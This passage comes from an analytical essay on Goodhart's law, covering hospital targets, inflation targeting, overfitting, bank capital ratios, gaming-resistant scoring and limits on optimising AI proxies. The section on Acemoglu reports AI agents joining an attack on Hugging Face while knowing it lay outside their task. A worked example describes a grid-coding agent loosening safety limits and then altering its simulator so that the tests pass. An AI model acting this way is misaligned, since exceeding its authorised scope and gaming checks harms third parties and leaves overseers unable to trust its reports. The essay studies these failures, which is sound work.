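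Later evidence is less favourable. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes work by Marques and colleagues, who studied English records for 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell sharply, but the total time patients spent waiting did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer having tests and assessments before joining the official list. This is consistent with hospitals first removing real delays and then, as the limit tightened, moving the remaining ones to where the target didn't apply. The 18-week limit closed much of this gap because it ran from the family doctor's referral.

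Edwards and Black (2023) describe hospitals still gaming the targets by taking people off waiting lists, or by moving emergency patients to potentially unsuitable places shortly before the four-hour limit. By then England had missed the 18-week standard for seven years, probably because of a shortage of staff and beds, and then the pandemic, more than the age of the target. In the early 2000s the government had increased health spending as well as threatening managers, and targets alone don't add staff or beds.

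### Three decades of inflation targets

The money targets of the 1970s and 1980s lost their usefulness within a few years, but the inflation targets that replaced them have lasted much longer. New Zealand adopted the first in 1990, Britain followed in 1992, and dozens of central banks now have one.

One reason is that the proxy is close to the goal, since a price index, unlike the money supply, measures inflation directly. Another is that few people gain by distorting the index. A bank could profit from the merry-go-round that inflated M3, but a shop has no reason to change its prices to improve the national index. In Britain the Office for National Statistics compiles the index, so the Bank of England doesn't produce the figures it is judged by. The statisticians update their basket of goods every year, but the cost of doing so doesn't rise steeply.

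The reliability of official statistics depends heavily on the independence of the agency that produces them. Argentina's government intervened in the national statistics agency in 2007, and for years afterwards the official inflation rate was far below private economists' estimates.

Inflation targeting has not always controlled inflation. British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, when the target was 2%. The price index still showed what was happening to prices, so this was a failure of control, not measurement. The target was also too narrow to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, which followed years of fairly stable inflation. Britain responded by keeping the target and making the system of control around it more complex, with a second committee at the Bank of England to watch for risks in the financial system.

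Goodhart's original sentence still applies to other relationships in the economy. If a central bank holds inflation near 2% whatever happens to unemployment, the old statistical link between the two fades. An economist who relied on that link would make poor forecasts, even though the policy was working.

### Cheaper checking and cheaper gaming

AI could reverse the growth in the time spent on control, because much of that time goes to paperwork. In Casalino and colleagues' survey, practices spent 15.1 hours per doctor each week on outside bodies' quality measures, and 12.5 of those hours went to entering information into medical records solely for those bodies. If AI did all of that data entry, the time spent would fall by 83%.

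The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI falls about 13-fold a year. If the cost of a reliable inspection fell as fast, an inspector who could afford to check 2% of cases this year could check 26% next year and all of them the year after. The saving may be smaller, though, because benchmark questions have known answers, while an inspector often has to find out what happened in a hospital or a bank.

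Technology also makes gaming cheaper. Kane wrote in the last century that the cost of getting round American banking restrictions had fallen steadily for twenty years. In 2013 he gave the example of deposit insurance, which covers up to $250,000 per customer at each bank. A network called CDARS can spread a customer's $50 million across enough banks to insure all of it, so the customer doesn't have to open accounts at 200 banks by hand. The network had over 3,000 members at the time.

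Even if checking and gaming became cheaper at the same rate, the balance between them could change. Suppose a loophole is worth £100,000 to a company but would cost £500,000 to find, so the company doesn't look for it. If costs fall 13-fold, finding it costs about £38,000, and the company has a reason to look. The inspector can now afford 13 times as many checks, but has to deal with loopholes that used to be too expensive to exploit. Once the inspector checks every case, further savings help only if they pay for better checks.

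A regulator's AI checker would be especially easy to game if companies could run it themselves. A company could write a thousand versions of a report, score them all and submit the best. As with best-of-n sampling, this could select the versions that the checker overrates most. Keeping the checker private would make this harder, and so would comparing reports with records that the company doesn't control.

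Cheaper computing won't necessarily speed up legislation either. Zhang's *From innovation delta to regulatory singularity* describes a widening gap between financial innovators and their regulators, and suggests ways for regulators to innovate faster. In the earlier example, banks took a year to find a loophole and regulators took three years to close it. If AI let banks find the next one in a week and regulators still needed three years, a loophole would be open more than 99% of the time. If regulators could also close one within a week, a loophole would be open half the time, less than before AI.

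## When do simple rules beat complex ones?

A regulator who closes a loophole every week will soon have a long rulebook fitted closely to past abuses. Statisticians call a similar problem overfitting, where a model fits old data so closely that it predicts new data badly.

### How a better fit can predict worse

Suppose a hospital wants to forecast demand for hip operations. Underlying demand was 1,200, 1,400 and 1,600 in the past three years and will be 1,800 next year. Chance moves each year's figure up or down by 100, so the hospital recorded 1,300, 1,300 and 1,700. A straight line fitted to these records misses them by about 70 to 130 operations and forecasts about 1,830 for next year. A curve with a squared term passes through all three records exactly and forecasts 2,500.

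One bad forecast might just be bad luck, so statisticians calculate the average squared error over all the records that chance could have produced. It has three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the average forecast is from underlying demand. Variance is how much the forecast would change if chance had produced different records. Noise is the random movement in next year's demand, which no model can predict.

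| Forecast | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the three records | 16 | 0.3 | 1 | 17.3 |
| Straight line | 0 | 2.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| Curve | 0 | 19 | 1 | 20 |

The simplest forecast ignores the upward trend, so it is almost as bad as the most complex one. Overly simple models also cause some of the failures at extreme scores that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

The best choice depends on the amount of data. Suppose underlying demand curves upwards, from 12 to 14, 17 and then 21. The straight line now has a squared bias of 2.8, but with one record a year it still beats the curve by a wide margin. If the hospital averaged its records with those of five similar hospitals, the line and the curve would do equally well. With more hospitals than that, the curve would do better.

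### Is Goodhart's law a kind of overfitting?

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher, argued in 2022 that overfitting and Goodhart's law have the same structure. Suppose an engineer trains a program on old photographs so that it can label new ones. Its score on the old photographs is the proxy, and its accuracy on new ones is the goal. Both improve at first. Later, accuracy on new photographs levels off, and then it often gets worse while the score on old ones continues to rise. Sohl-Dickstein calls this last stage the strong version of Goodhart's law and thinks it also explains failures in schools, science and politics.

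Engineers have several remedies for overfitting, and he suggests social versions of them:

- They penalise extreme settings in a model. A court could similarly charge an organisation fees that rise with the square of the number of lawsuits it files.
- They add random noise during training. A college could award places by a lottery that favours higher-ranked applicants, which would make small improvements to an application less valuable.
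- They stop training early. A research funder could leave little time between announcing a grant and the deadline, so that applicants spend less effort on polishing proposals.
- They use a smaller model. A government could limit how many people a lobbying group employs.

He offers these as ideas to explore and doesn't claim that all of them are good.

The overfitting analogy supports simple rules less than it seems to. Overfitting is caused by complexity in the program being trained. In the analogy, that program corresponds to the school or the bank, and the training data corresponds to the regulator's measure. More training data usually reduces overfitting, so the analogy favours richer measurement. It favours simpler rules when the regulator is the one fitting a model, for example by deriving a formula for bank safety from a few past failures.

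Engineers also have an advantage over most institutions because they can keep some photographs out of training and use them to see when accuracy starts to fall. The national tests that exposed inflated scores in Kentucky provided a similar check, but few regulators have anything like them. Photographs also don't change in response to the program, whereas banks and schools respond to rules.

Sohl-Dickstein's strong version, that effectively optimising a proxy makes the goal worse, is also too broad to be a general law. If the proxy's errors are normally distributed and independent of the goal, selecting harder on the proxy continues to improve the goal. England's waiting-time targets also got patients treated sooner, despite the gaming.

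### Very large models can recover

Overfitting doesn't always get worse as a model grows. In a small demonstration, Sohl-Dickstein fitted three models to the same ten data points. A model with 4 parameters missed some points but gave a smooth curve. One with 10 parameters went through every point, but its curve swung wildly elsewhere. One with 10,000 parameters also went through every point, and its curve was smooth again.

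Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019, because the error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found it the same year in the kinds of neural network used for images and translation.

A linear model shows why this happens. Suppose an engineer has 100 training examples with a noise variance of 1 and independent, normally distributed inputs. When several parameter settings fit the examples exactly, training picks the one with the smallest parameters. With p parameters, the variance of the predictions is p/(99 − p) when p is below 99 and 100/(p − 101) when p is above 101.

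| Parameters | Variance of predictions |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 |
| 98 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 |
| 110 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

With about 100 parameters, the model can only just fit the examples, so it needs extreme parameter values to match their noise. With 1,000, it can fit them in many ways, and training leads to one with small parameter values. The table leaves out bias, which may rise in the largest models because small parameters can understate real effects.

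Double descent shows that added complexity does not always make prediction steadily worse. An engineer who tried 50, 90 and 98 parameters would have drawn the wrong conclusion about 1,000. Larger reward models also did better in Gao and colleagues' experiments, though performance did not get worse at intermediate sizes.

The result doesn't carry over easily to rulebooks. Large models recover because training favours mild solutions, and nothing similar happens when an agency keeps adding rules. Nakkiran and colleagues also later showed that a well-chosen penalty on large parameters can remove the rise in error at intermediate model sizes, so that rise is partly due to fitting with too little constraint.

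### Dividing money equally

Investment allows a direct comparison between a complex rule and a very simple one. The standard formula, mean-variance optimisation, is used to find the mix of assets with the best balance of return and risk. It needs estimates of each asset's average return, how much that return varies, and how each pair of assets moves together, which comes to 350 estimates for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. The simple rule divides the money equally among the assets and needs no estimates.

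*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared the equal split with 14 models on seven sets of market data. The models included the standard formula, versions that pull extreme estimates towards the average, portfolios chosen only to minimise risk, and versions that ban bets on falling prices. The data included American industries and the stock markets of several countries.

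None of the 14 models consistently beat the equal split on return per unit of risk, the safe return an investor would accept in exchange for the portfolio, or the amount of trading required. The models had better theory behind them, but errors in their estimates outweighed the benefit.

Using figures typical of the American stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues also calculated that the standard formula and its extensions would need about 3,000 months of data to beat the equal split with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months with 50. Investors typically use 120 months.

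Average returns are especially hard to estimate. If an asset's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average estimated from ten years of data has a typical error of 6.3 points, which could easily be larger than the true average. With 250 years of data, the typical error would still be 1.3 points.

The estimate that a complex investment formula takes 500 years to pay off applies to particular formulas with 50 assets, and assumes that markets behave the same way for centuries. Collins warns in *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* that the academic record is messier than the popular retelling, in which investors have to wait until the year 2500 for the complex formula to pay off.

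*Why Naive 1/N Diversification Is Not So Naive* shows that an equal split across assets becomes the best possible portfolio as the number of assets grows, if a single common factor drives their returns and the other risks average out. It also finds that with few assets, mixing the equal split with an estimated portfolio can do better than the equal split alone, because the mixture accepts some bias to reduce variance. Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The Equally Weighted Portfolio Still Remains a Challenging Benchmark*, repeated the original comparison and found that the equal split is still hard to beat.

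This is strong evidence that estimation error can cancel the advantage of a better theory. It is not evidence about gaming, because companies don't alter their returns to get a larger share of one investor's portfolio.

### Simple and complex rules for banks

Banks respond to the rules regulators set for them. Regulators require a bank to have enough capital, which is the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio gives safer assets less weight, so a bank needs less capital for a mortgage than for a risky business loan.

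Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros of the Bank of England criticised the growth of the risk-weighted approach in *The Dog and the Frisbee* (2012). Basel I, the first international agreement on bank capital, was 30 pages long, while Basel II was 347 and Basel III was 616. Large banks could use their own models to set risk weights, and the number of calculations for such a bank had risen from single figures to several million.

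Haldane and Madouros used end-2006 data on about 100 large international banks to compare those that later failed with those that survived the financial crisis. The difference in leverage ratios was statistically significant at the 1% level, but the difference in risk-weighted ratios was not significant.

David Aikman and colleagues found much the same in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously* (2014), using data on 116 banks in 25 countries. Simple indicators often predicted failure better than complex ones. A short decision tree, which sorted banks with a few yes-or-no questions, did about as well as a regression that used more information. In simulations, simple methods of setting capital requirements sometimes did better than complex models, particularly when data was scarce or losses had a heavy tail.

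Goodhart's law could also explain these results. In 2006 the risk-weighted ratio was the main international target, while most countries outside North America had no binding leverage ratio, so banks had a strong reason to make their risk-weighted ratios look good and less reason to manage their leverage ratios. As with Kentucky's school tests, the lower-stakes measure was more informative. The leverage ratio may have done better more because it was less of a target than because it was simpler.

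A leverage ratio is also easy to game once it binds. It treats all assets alike, so a bank at the limit can earn more by replacing government bonds with risky loans. A bank can also hide assets for a few days. Lehman Brothers used an accounting device to take about $50 billion off its balance sheet at the end of a quarter in 2008 because investors and rating agencies were watching its leverage.

Using both ratios blocks some of these tricks. Suppose a bank has £4 billion of capital, and safe assets have a risk weight of 20% while risky ones have 100%. The minimum leverage ratio is 3% and the minimum risk-weighted ratio is 8%, as in Basel III.

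| Rule in force | What the bank could hold |
|---|---|
| Leverage ratio only | £133 billion, all risky |
| Risk-weighted ratio only | £250 billion, all safe |
| Both | £133 billion, with at most £29 billion risky |

If the bank followed only the risk-weighted rule, a 2% fall in the value of its supposedly safe assets would wipe out its capital. The leverage rule alone would let it put all its money into risky loans. Each rule covers the other's main weakness, so two crude measures are better here than either one alone. Even together, the rules don't protect against a bank that misreports its total assets, because both ratios depend on that figure.

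### When people know the formula

*Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), co-written by the economist the law is named after, models what happens when people respond to a published formula. In the model, a lender fits a scoring formula to past data that nobody had manipulated. Future applicants know the formula and can change their own inputs to it, at a cost that rises with the square of the change.

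Suppose the formula gives a weight of 2 to an applicant's savings, and raising apparent savings by a units costs the applicant 2a². The applicant does best by raising them by 0.5, which adds 1 point to the score and costs 0.5. If the weight were 1, the applicant would raise them by only 0.25 and gain 0.25 points, so halving the weight cuts the score inflation to a quarter. In general, if raising each feature by a units costs ca²/2, the applicant inflates the score by the sum of the squared weights divided by c.

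Statisticians already reduce weights to prevent overfitting, a technique called shrinkage, and the formula shows that this also reduces gaming. That is a good argument for keeping weights small, but also for spreading them over several inputs. If the lender replaces one input weighted 2 with two equally hard to manipulate inputs weighted 1 each, the inflation falls from 1 point to 0.5. Hennessy and Goodhart find the same effect when a lender averages two formulas, and the reduction is greatest when the formulas use different inputs.

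If inflating a score costs every applicant the same, the lender can subtract the expected inflation from every score. This makes the scores accurate again, but applicants keep paying to inflate them, because anyone who stopped would get too low a score. Hennessy and Goodhart point out that the lender doesn't bear this cost, and so shrinks the weights less than would be best for society.

The subtraction works less well when costs differ. An applicant with half the costs would gain 2 points from the same formula. If the lender subtracts 1.5 points from everyone, this does not restore the honest ranking, because the applicant with lower costs is still half a point too high and the other is half a point too low.

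### A test with phones in Kenya

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) tested a more precise correction on 1,557 people in Kenya. Lenders there base loan decisions on how people use their phones, and borrowers have learned to change their behaviour to qualify for more credit. The researchers built an app that collected similar data and paid people according to it.

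They first measured how hard each behaviour was to change by offering randomly chosen payments, such as 3 Kenyan shillings for each text message sent. For each US cent of incentive, people sent about 25 more texts but called only 0.5 more people during working hours. Incoming messages and calls were harder to manipulate than outgoing ones. Complex measures, such as how much the length of calls varied, were harder to manipulate than simple ones, such as their average length.

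The researchers then offered people up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having a high income or some other characteristic. Some of the app's formulas came from standard methods, while others gave less weight to behaviour that the researchers had measured as easy to fake. When people learned how the formula worked, the standard formulas lost 23% of their predictive performance on average, while the others lost about 8%.

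These robust formulas had only three inputs, like the standard ones, and people could still understand them. Most of the added complexity was in choosing the formula, which took weeks of experiments. However, the predictions were often poor to begin with. Three inputs explained about 2% of the variation in income and less than 1% of the variation in intelligence test scores, so the experiment is better evidence about resistance to gaming than about useful accuracy.

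Björkegren and colleagues also simulated the usual industry practice of updating a formula after people have gamed it. They chose an example in which the best predictor was also the easiest to fake.

| Formula | Squared error if nobody responds | Squared error once people respond |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.3 | 3,961 |
| Updated once | 3.3 | 626 |
| Updated three times | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| Updated 1,000 times | 9.2 | 2.0 |
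| Robust, costs known | 9.2 | 1.9 |
| Robust, costs wrong | 6.9 | 10.8 |

The robust formula does much worse than the standard one if there is no gaming. Its advantage shrinks when the designer misjudges the costs, but it still does far better than the standard formula. Updating the formula eventually works if the designer keeps all the old data. A designer who uses only the latest data never stops switching between trusting the easy measure and distrusting it.

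Simplifying a formula by dropping inputs can even make it easier to game. In another simulation, a standard method for choosing a few inputs first dropped the one that was hard to fake, because the easily faked one had predicted better in data without gaming. Shrinking all the weights would have reduced gaming, but dropping that input removed the better safeguard against it.

More inputs don't always help either. Björkegren and colleagues cite work by Niehaus and others, who found that using more indicators of poverty can make aid less likely to reach the right people when officials are corrupt, because eligibility becomes harder to verify. People may also lie in response to new questions. After a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people reported 16% fewer of them in a follow-up survey.

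### Hiding the formula

Another option is to stop people from knowing exactly what counts. Researchers found that after local officials in Colombia learned the formula for welfare eligibility, manipulation reached the equivalent of 7% of the national health and social security budget.

In *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision* (2018), Florian Ederer, Richard Holden and Margaret Meyer model an employer who wants effort on two tasks and a worker who privately knows which is easier. If the employer announces how each task will be paid, the worker can concentrate on the easier one. The employer can encourage a better balance by making the worker unsure which task will count for more.

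Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and a coin toss afterwards decides which task earns £10 an hour. Spending all ten hours on one task earns either £100 or nothing. Splitting the time equally earns £50 whatever happens, so a worker who dislikes risk will probably split it, unless one task is much harder than the other.

A worker who dislikes risk will want higher pay to accept the uncertainty. Ederer and colleagues find that hiding the weights is more likely to be worthwhile when the employer needs both tasks done together, the worker only weakly prefers one task to the other, and the worker is quite averse to risk. It also works better when errors in measuring the two tasks are small or closely related. A worker who doesn't mind risk could still put all ten hours into the easier task.

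Secrecy is harder to defend when the measure decides who gets a loan or welfare, since the people affected may have a right to know the reasons. The Kenyan result suggests that regulators sometimes don't need secrecy. If an open, robust formula loses only 8% of its performance, keeping the formula secret can't improve performance by much more than that.

Manheim suggests a compromise: the designer publishes a list of possible measures in advance, then decides which to drop or give less weight after the results are in. People then know roughly what counts, but effort spent on gaming one measure may be wasted. An independent third party should make the choice, because managers could otherwise pick the measures that justified a decision they had already made.

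He also recommends trying to game a measure before adopting it. A designer might discover, for example, that counting classroom hours would discourage teachers from preparing lessons. But adding a separate requirement for every useful activity would stop teachers from deciding which ones their pupils need. Complex combinations of measures are harder to game, but they also make it harder for the designer to see how teachers might game them and for teachers to know what to aim for.

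A single figure can mislead. Suppose district A has equal numbers of richer and poorer pupils, who average 72 and 52. In district B the averages are 70 and 50, but 90% of pupils are richer. District A does better for both groups, yet its overall average is 62 and B's is 68. Manheim cites real school rankings that reverse in this way. Reporting the two groups separately adds a number and removes the error, although setting a pass mark for each group could bring back the problem with California's school awards.

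### Acemoglu's case for narrower AI

The economist Daron Acemoglu applied the argument for simplicity to AI in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (2026). He was responding to security breaches by AI agents, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents noted that the attack was outside their task's scope, but continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were taking part.

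Acemoglu suspects that AI companies are creating "distorted intelligence". They train a general model to score well on coding, then on legal work, then on mathematics, and each round of training changes the whole model. He thinks this may be a form of overfitting, in which each new skill distorts the model's behaviour in other areas. In his October 2026 article he calls for simpler metrics that are harder to game, and for models confined to clearly defined areas such as legal work.

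The proposal's two parts, limiting what a model can do and using simpler metrics, need separate arguments. Limiting what a model can do reduces the harm when it cheats, whatever caused the cheating. An AI legal assistant that can't run programs can still invent a citation, but it can't break into another company's computers. Simpler metrics are less certain to help, because a simple metric can still be easy to game. In Kenya, complex measures of phone use were harder to fake than simple ones.

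Some evidence also goes against Acemoglu's explanation. Some general-purpose models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, hardly ever cheated in Gray Swan's tests, so general training doesn't always have this effect. A better test would train copies of the same model on either one skill or many, then compare how often they cheat on unrelated tasks.

In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, Gans (2026), also an economist, objects that a model can be both superintelligent and distorted. He describes Acemoglu's solution as putting walls around the use of AI, and argues that this would prevent useful experiments and leave the rest to a few organisations. He would prefer to deal with problems as they appear, as societies do with people. That is reasonable for errors that someone can notice and correct, but much less so for a breach that does lasting damage before anyone notices.

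### Choosing between them

These cases suggest several conditions to check before making a rule simpler or more complex.

| Condition | Favours a simpler rule | Favours a more complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Few past cases for each quantity to estimate | Many relevant cases, or a reliable way to limit overfitting |
| Stability | The future may differ from the past | The same relationships are likely to hold |
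| Gaming | Extra inputs are easy to fake | Extra inputs are hard to fake, or improving one worsens another |
| Checking | Officials can't verify more inputs | Independent records make verification cheap |
| Coverage | The simple measure captures most of the goal | It leaves out something people would then neglect |

The conditions often conflict. Large bank failures are rare, which makes detailed risk models unreliable and favours the leverage ratio. But banks respond quickly to whichever ratio constrains them, which favours having two ratios that are hard to game in the same way. A regulator can address both problems by using a few crude measures with different weaknesses and focusing on checking the figures that go into them.

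## Is it better to specify more or to optimise less?

Checking the figures behind a few crude measures doesn't protect anything the measures leave out. A bank can meet both capital ratios and still mislead its customers. Its regulator could write more of what it wants into the rules, or make less depend on the existing rules. AI developers face the same choice when they know a reward omits part of what they want.

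### What happens to the things a proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world where people value several attributes, but limited resources mean that raising one eventually lowers another. The proxy counts only some of these attributes. One example is a website's recommendation system, whose designers value advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community well-being. Their goal is the sum of the four amounts, whose squares can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement.

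Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and variety and well-being at 7 each.

| Stage of optimisation | Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system does what the designers hoped. Raising an attribute from 1 to 2 uses far fewer resources than keeping another at 7, so the trade is worthwhile. After the midpoint, each gain in revenue is worth less than what is given up for it, but the system keeps making the trade because the proxy is still rising.

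Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were any higher, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes.

In this example, specifying more helps. The goal ends at 10 if the designers reward one attribute, 14.1 if they reward two, 17.3 if they reward three and 20 if they reward four. Each addition helps less than the one before, but the third is enough to leave the website better off than when it started.

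The result is much worse if an omitted attribute can fall a long way. Suppose well-being could drop to −100, and that letting it drop freed a few resources for the other three attributes. Optimising a proxy that covered only those three would cause a large overall loss, because they would gain only a few points. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this holds generally when trade-offs get steadily worse the further they go. The designers can then end up arbitrarily badly off, however many attributes they include, if a single omitted one has a low enough minimum.

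The model assumes that everything people value competes for the same resources. In practice, better articles might both bring in more advertising and benefit the community, and then omitting well-being would matter less. The model also assumes that the system optimises as far as it can.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares specifying everything a designer wants in a reward to writing a contract that covers every possible event. Contracts between people almost always have gaps, and people rely on law and shared norms to fill them. An AI system with an incomplete reward has no such help unless someone builds it in, and the paper suggests this as a subject for research.

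### How many bits does a safe objective need?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate a minimum for how much a designer would have to specify. They consider an agent that understands the world very well and picks whatever leads to the highest-scoring outcome. One example is a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. An agent that acted at random would do little damage, because engineers would reject its changes. A highly capable agent, rewarded for reducing outages and passing tests in a simulator, might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

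The result depends on three quantities:

- The safety threshold, t, is the lowest average value that people would accept, on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1.
- The baseline, b, describes an agent that fully optimises an objective unrelated to what people want. It is the best average value such an agent could achieve, plus half the standard deviation of that value.
- Attainability, p, is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, judged before anyone knows how the world will turn out. The theorem uses the most attainable outcome.

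If the agent meets the safety threshold, its objective must contain at least this many bits of information about what people want:

bits ≥ [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))] / p

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. For a threshold t of 0.5 and a baseline b of 0.01, it is about 2.3 bits. If attainability is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 0.3 gigabytes.

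The division by p arises because the designer has to write the objective before knowing what the agent will be able to do. With an attainability of one in a billion, it is as if the world could be in any of a billion states, each with its own set of reachable outcomes. The agent will choose the highest-scoring outcome in whichever set it gets. The designer therefore has to write an objective that ranks a safe outcome highest in each of the billion sets, which takes about 2.3 bits per set.

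When a person picks the better of two answers, the choice conveys at most one bit, so a designer who relied on such choices would need at least 2.3 billion of them. Gao and colleagues used 100,000. But 2.3 billion bits is only about 0.3 gigabytes, far less than the many terabytes of text that language models learn from, some of which is about what people value. With these inputs, specifying a safe objective would be demanding but not obviously out of reach.

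Marklund and colleagues think the amount of specification actually required is prohibitively large. In their grid example, an outcome is the complete record of future requests, data and logs, and they suppose that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes. Multiplying that by an attainability factor in the millions or billions gives millions or billions of terabytes. With a threshold of 0.5, the formula gives one terabyte before that multiplication only if the baseline is about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Such a small baseline is more plausible than it looks, since nearly every possible terabyte of data is gibberish. But nobody has estimated the baseline for a real system, and the conclusion depends heavily on it.

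The proof also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. If a designer tells the agent that a blackout in Leeds would be bad, the agent learns nothing about whether a blackout in York would be bad. People and language models both generalise much better than this agent does.

Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value. The formula then uses the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a group. They argue that this changes little because similar outcomes will tend to be attainable together or not at all, which is the case most favourable to their conclusion. If instead a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the chance that the agent can reach at least one is about one in a thousand, and the requirement falls from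 2.3 billion bits to about 2,300. Real outcomes are presumably somewhere between these extremes, so the requirement could fall anywhere in a very wide range.

The other major assumption is that the objective stays fixed. A designer who has to cover a billion possible states in advance needs 2.3 bits for each, while one who could wait to see which state occurs before specifying what to do might need only 2.3 bits in total.

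The theorem covers objectives that depend only on outcomes, so it also doesn't apply to an AI system that copies what people do. Being limited to what people would do makes such a system safer but also less useful, since it can't find a cure that no doctor would have thought of. Marklund and colleagues add that today's language models usually stop learning before release, and may not be maximising any objective when people use them.

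### Choosing from the top few per cent

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any number of bits, however small, there is a proxy that uses no more than that many bits, and a level of optimisation pressure, with which the agent does better than the best it could do knowing nothing about the world or about people's wishes. The result requires only that some of the behaviours that looked equally good in advance sometimes turn out better than others. In the proof, a KL penalty for moving away from the starting behaviour limits optimisation.

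The theorem shows that a suitable limit exists but not how to find it, and the improvement might be very small. An invented example shows how narrow the useful range can be. Suppose a system has 1,000 possible actions and starts out equally likely to take any of them:

- 900 ordinary actions score 0 on the proxy and are worth 0.
- 99 good actions score 1 and are worth 1.
- One dangerous action scores 2 and is worth −10.

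Under a KL penalty, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(λM), where M is its proxy score and λ is the optimisation pressure. The average value is 0.09 when λ is 0 and rises to 0.18 when λ is about 1.4. It then falls to −0.6 when λ is 3 and approaches −10 as λ increases further.

The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different kind of limit in *Quantilizers* (2016). A quantiliser ranks the actions it might ordinarily take by their proxy scores, keeps a fixed fraction with the highest scores and picks one of them at random.

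| Share of actions kept | Average value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.09 |
| Top 50% | 0.18 |
| Top 10% | 0.89 |
| Top 1% | −0.10 |
| Best action only | −10 |

The quantiliser does better here than the KL penalty because it treats everything above the cut-off alike, while the penalty makes the dangerous action more likely than any of the good ones. But a designer who didn't know about the dangerous action could easily have chosen 1% instead of 10%.

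Choosing from the top 1% does limit the damage, because it can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as it was before. Expected harm of any kind can therefore rise at most 100-fold, even if the designer doesn't know what the harm is. In the example, the expected harm from the dangerous action rises by the full 100-fold, from 0.01 to 1. Picking the best of 100 answers has the same limit.

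A quantiliser's limit on harm depends on how safe the behaviour it imitates is. If people doing a job in the usual way cause a disaster once in a million attempts, a quantiliser that imitates them and picks from the top 1% could cause one in every 10,000. This factor of 100 can also multiply over a sequence of choices, so a harm that takes three separate steps could become 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, times as likely.

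When the proxy is harmless, a quantiliser reduces performance without any benefit. With normal errors and a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and goal, picking the option with the highest proxy score out of 10,000 gives an expected goal value 3.1 standard deviations above average. A random pick from the top 1% by proxy score gives 2.1, so the designer loses about a third of the gain.

### Knowing when to stop

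Jacek Karwowski and colleagues worked out a rule for stopping training early in *Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning* (2023). They represent a system's behaviour as a point in space, with coordinates that record how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward is a direction in that space. Training moves the point in the direction of the proxy reward until it reaches the edge of what is possible, then it has to turn and slide along that edge.

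The goal also has a direction, and the score on the goal keeps rising as long as the point moves at less than 90° to that direction. Suppose the designer knows only that this direction is within some angle θ of the proxy's. If training stops as soon as the point is moving at more than 90° − θ to the proxy's direction, the score on the goal can't have fallen along the way.

The recommendation system can illustrate this, although that example uses a sphere and Karwowski and colleagues' proof concerns problems with flat edges. The angle between the proxy (revenue and engagement) and the goal (all four attributes) is 45°. The table shows where training would stop if the designers assumed other angles.

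| Angle the designers assume | Revenue and engagement, each | Variety and well-being, each | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75° | 1.8 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| 60° | 3.5 | 6.1 | 19.3 |
| 45° (correct) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 30° | 6.1 | 3.5 | 19.3 |
| 0° (never stop) | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |

If they know the correct angle, they get the best possible result with only two of the four attributes in the proxy. If they assume 75° to be safe, they get about a third of the available gain. If they assume more than about 82°, they don't start at all under the rule. So how much they lose by stopping early depends mostly on how well they know the angle, and learning the angle requires some independent evidence about the goal.

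Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a stricter limit, which allows the system to improve the attributes in the proxy only if it leaves all the others unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then also a gain in the goal. But variety and well-being use 98 of the 100 units of resources at the start, so revenue and engagement couldn't rise and the goal would stay at 16. The rule also requires the system to recognise everything it mustn't change, which brings back much of the difficulty of specifying those things.

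### Weak incentives for people

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom made a similar argument about employees. Many jobs combine tasks that the employer can measure with tasks that it can't. A bonus for the measured tasks draws time away from the others, so the employer may do better with a small bonus or none.

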